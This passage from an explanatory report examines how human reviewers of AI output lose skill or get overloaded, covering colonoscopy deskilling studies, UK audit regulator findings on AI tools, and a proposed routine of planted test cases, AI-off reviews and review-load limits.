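| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases, but the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase. That group had also gained about a year and a half of experience by then, which could hide a loss of skill.

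The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. That would be little help to an office that keeps using its model and relies on reviewers to notice when it fails.

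A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and others also found no decline in doctors' performance on colonoscopies done without the software, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered one centre and that developers of the software were on the research team. Ordinary learning over the three years could also have masked some loss of skill.

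Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the job, which is harmless as long as someone preserves the skills needed when the software fails. They recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate performance figures for work with and without it. Neither measure has yet been shown to prevent a loss of skill. Spotting a shape on a video is quite different from searching for a source or testing an argument, so for people who review text, these studies are only a warning.

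### More drafts than people can read

Generative models can produce work much faster than people can check it. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang draw on a 2026 New Zealand industry panel on generative AI to describe staff who use a model to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, often on a subject they know little about. An expert then needs hours to correct it. The writer used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and these shares have now roughly reversed.

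Suppose a careful review takes three hours and a reviewer has six hours a day for reviewing. The reviewer can finish two reports a day, while a colleague who produces a report every half hour can send twelve in the same six hours. The office would need six reviewers for each such writer. With only one reviewer, each report gets 30 minutes, or 36 seconds a page for a 50-page report.

According to Tate and Yang, overloaded reviewers sometimes "let it go". Some burn out and leave, and the junior colleagues who replace them may be more willing to trust the model's text. Companies that hire fewer juniors may also run short of experts later. This account relies on what practitioners said, and nobody on the panel counted missed faults, so an office can't use it to estimate how quickly accuracy falls as the load rises.

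The experiments give some idea of how long each item takes to check. In the first round of the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, unaided raters checked 25.2 sentences an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. In the later round, when three of the four groups had help, the average was 13.0 an hour, or one every 4.6 minutes. The more experienced raters may have been more careful, so the help may not explain the whole difference. Still, an office that planned around the first speed would give its reviewers almost twice as much work as they could do at the second.

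There is less evidence about what happens when people have too little time. In Huang and colleagues' theory, a tight enough time limit rules out thorough checking, so workers check less or hand over more of the work. The hurried students in the HAAC study submitted nearly all the model's drafts unedited. But in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, a time limit did not make people follow wrong advice more often.

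The direct remedy for rushed review is to limit how many items each reviewer receives, based on how long a careful review takes. When the queue exceeds the limit, the office can hire reviewers, produce fewer drafts, or release some work without review and say so. It can also require writers to check their own drafts before sending them on, which returns some of the work to the people who can create drafts with almost no effort.

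### What audit firms measure

Accounting firms have long experience of documenting and inspecting their own checks, but the largest ones in the UK did not know whether their automated tools improved audits. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, asked BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC how they approved and monitored these tools. Its *Thematic Review* (2025) reports that none of the six formally measured the tools' effect on audit quality. The firms mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage licences, and one had usage targets.

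Usage figures don't show whether auditors catch more errors with a tool, or whether they check its output at all. A firm that sets usage targets can even end up rewarding people for using a tool where it does harm. The FRC encouraged firms to develop quality measures so that they could identify tools that were not having the desired effect.

The firms answered in 2024, and their practices may have changed since. Most of the tools were not generative models. Some analysed accounting entries to find unusual transactions. The firms used generative AI mainly for chatbots and similar aids. Generative tools are harder to monitor because the same tool can do many tasks and its output depends on what the auditor asks.

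In March 2026 the FRC published guidance on generative AI and on AI agents, which can carry out several steps on their own. No other audit regulator had issued such guidance, according to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026). The *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) treats human review as one of four safeguards, alongside system design, testing before use, and staff training and rules. It allows firms to review less when a tool has consistently done well in tests and staff know how to use it.

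This is reasonable, since checking everything equally would waste effort. But reviewers have little reason to check a tool that does well in tests. A firm that wants less review should decide how much less, and then measure whether people still do the rest. The FRC warns that automation bias can lead a person to make a poor decision when an AI agent needs approval to continue. It also names the gradual loss of human expertise as a risk to firms, but leaves it out of the guidance, which covers only the quality of individual audits. A firm could therefore follow the guidance closely and still not notice that its auditors were losing skills.

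### An upkeep routine

An office can combine the remedies into a routine. Most of them are sensible precautions with little direct evidence behind them.

| Task | Purpose | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Mix in cases with known answers | Show whether reviewers still catch the model's errors | Tested as a way to measure accuracy, but not as a way to keep reviewers alert over months |
| Have reviewers do some cases without the model | Keep skills in use and show whether the help still helps | The repeated comparison revealed a change in the fact-checking study; the effect on skills is untested |
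| Record overrides and how they turned out | Show whether reviewers' changes improve the result | Useful for measurement, but untested as a remedy |
| Limit each reviewer's load | Leave enough time for checking | Supported by theory and reviewers' accounts, but untested as a workplace rule |
| Name a person who answers for the decision | Give someone the duty and power to act on the results | Already a rule in UK auditing, but its effect on accuracy is untested |

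The known-answer cases should look like ordinary work and must include some that the model gets wrong. Researchers have similarly planted errors in papers. The office has to remove its planted errors before the work goes further. Telling reviewers afterwards what they missed also gives them feedback they might never get from real cases.

Planting a few errors per reviewer is useful for judging a team but not an individual. If ten reviewers each see 20 planted errors in a quarter and the team catches 60% of the 200, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. For one reviewer with 20, it is more than 20 points, so the office should not discipline anyone on that basis.

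Planted errors might also strengthen the incentive to check. In the earlier example, the worker stopped checking when fewer than about 16% of answers were wrong. If the AI's real error rate is 10%, planting errors in seven of every hundred cases would raise the share of wrong answers to just over 16%. This works only if catching a planted error matters to reviewers as much as catching a real one, and nobody has tested the calculation on people.

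The office should randomly select the cases that people review without the model. If reviewers choose when to switch it off, they may do so for easy cases, and the comparison will have the same weakness as the Polish study, in which the two groups of patients may have differed. Reviewers also need to do the whole task for these cases, including the search for evidence, because they practise that part least when a model does it for them.

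A record of overrides should contain the model's answer, the reviewer's answer, the reason for the change and the right answer if it later emerges, so that the office can see which overrides were mistaken. The office also needs to recheck a random sample of the answers reviewers accepted, to find model errors they missed.

The person who is accountable for a decision needs enough time to oversee it and the authority to reduce the review load, change the review screen or suspend the model. Without both, accountability only determines who is blamed. ICAS's *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* explains that in UK auditing, firms and "Responsible Individuals" remain accountable for the use of AI and the quality of the audit.

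The office also has to decide when to repeat its original tests. Most of the firms the FRC examined reapproved a tool only when it changed. Two also asked the people in charge of each tool to confirm every year that nothing important had changed, and one required a new approval at least every three years. The later round of the fact-checking study showed that changes outside the tool matter too. A new group of reviewers, a different mix of cases or a sharp rise in volume should therefore trigger a new test, just as a new version of the model does.
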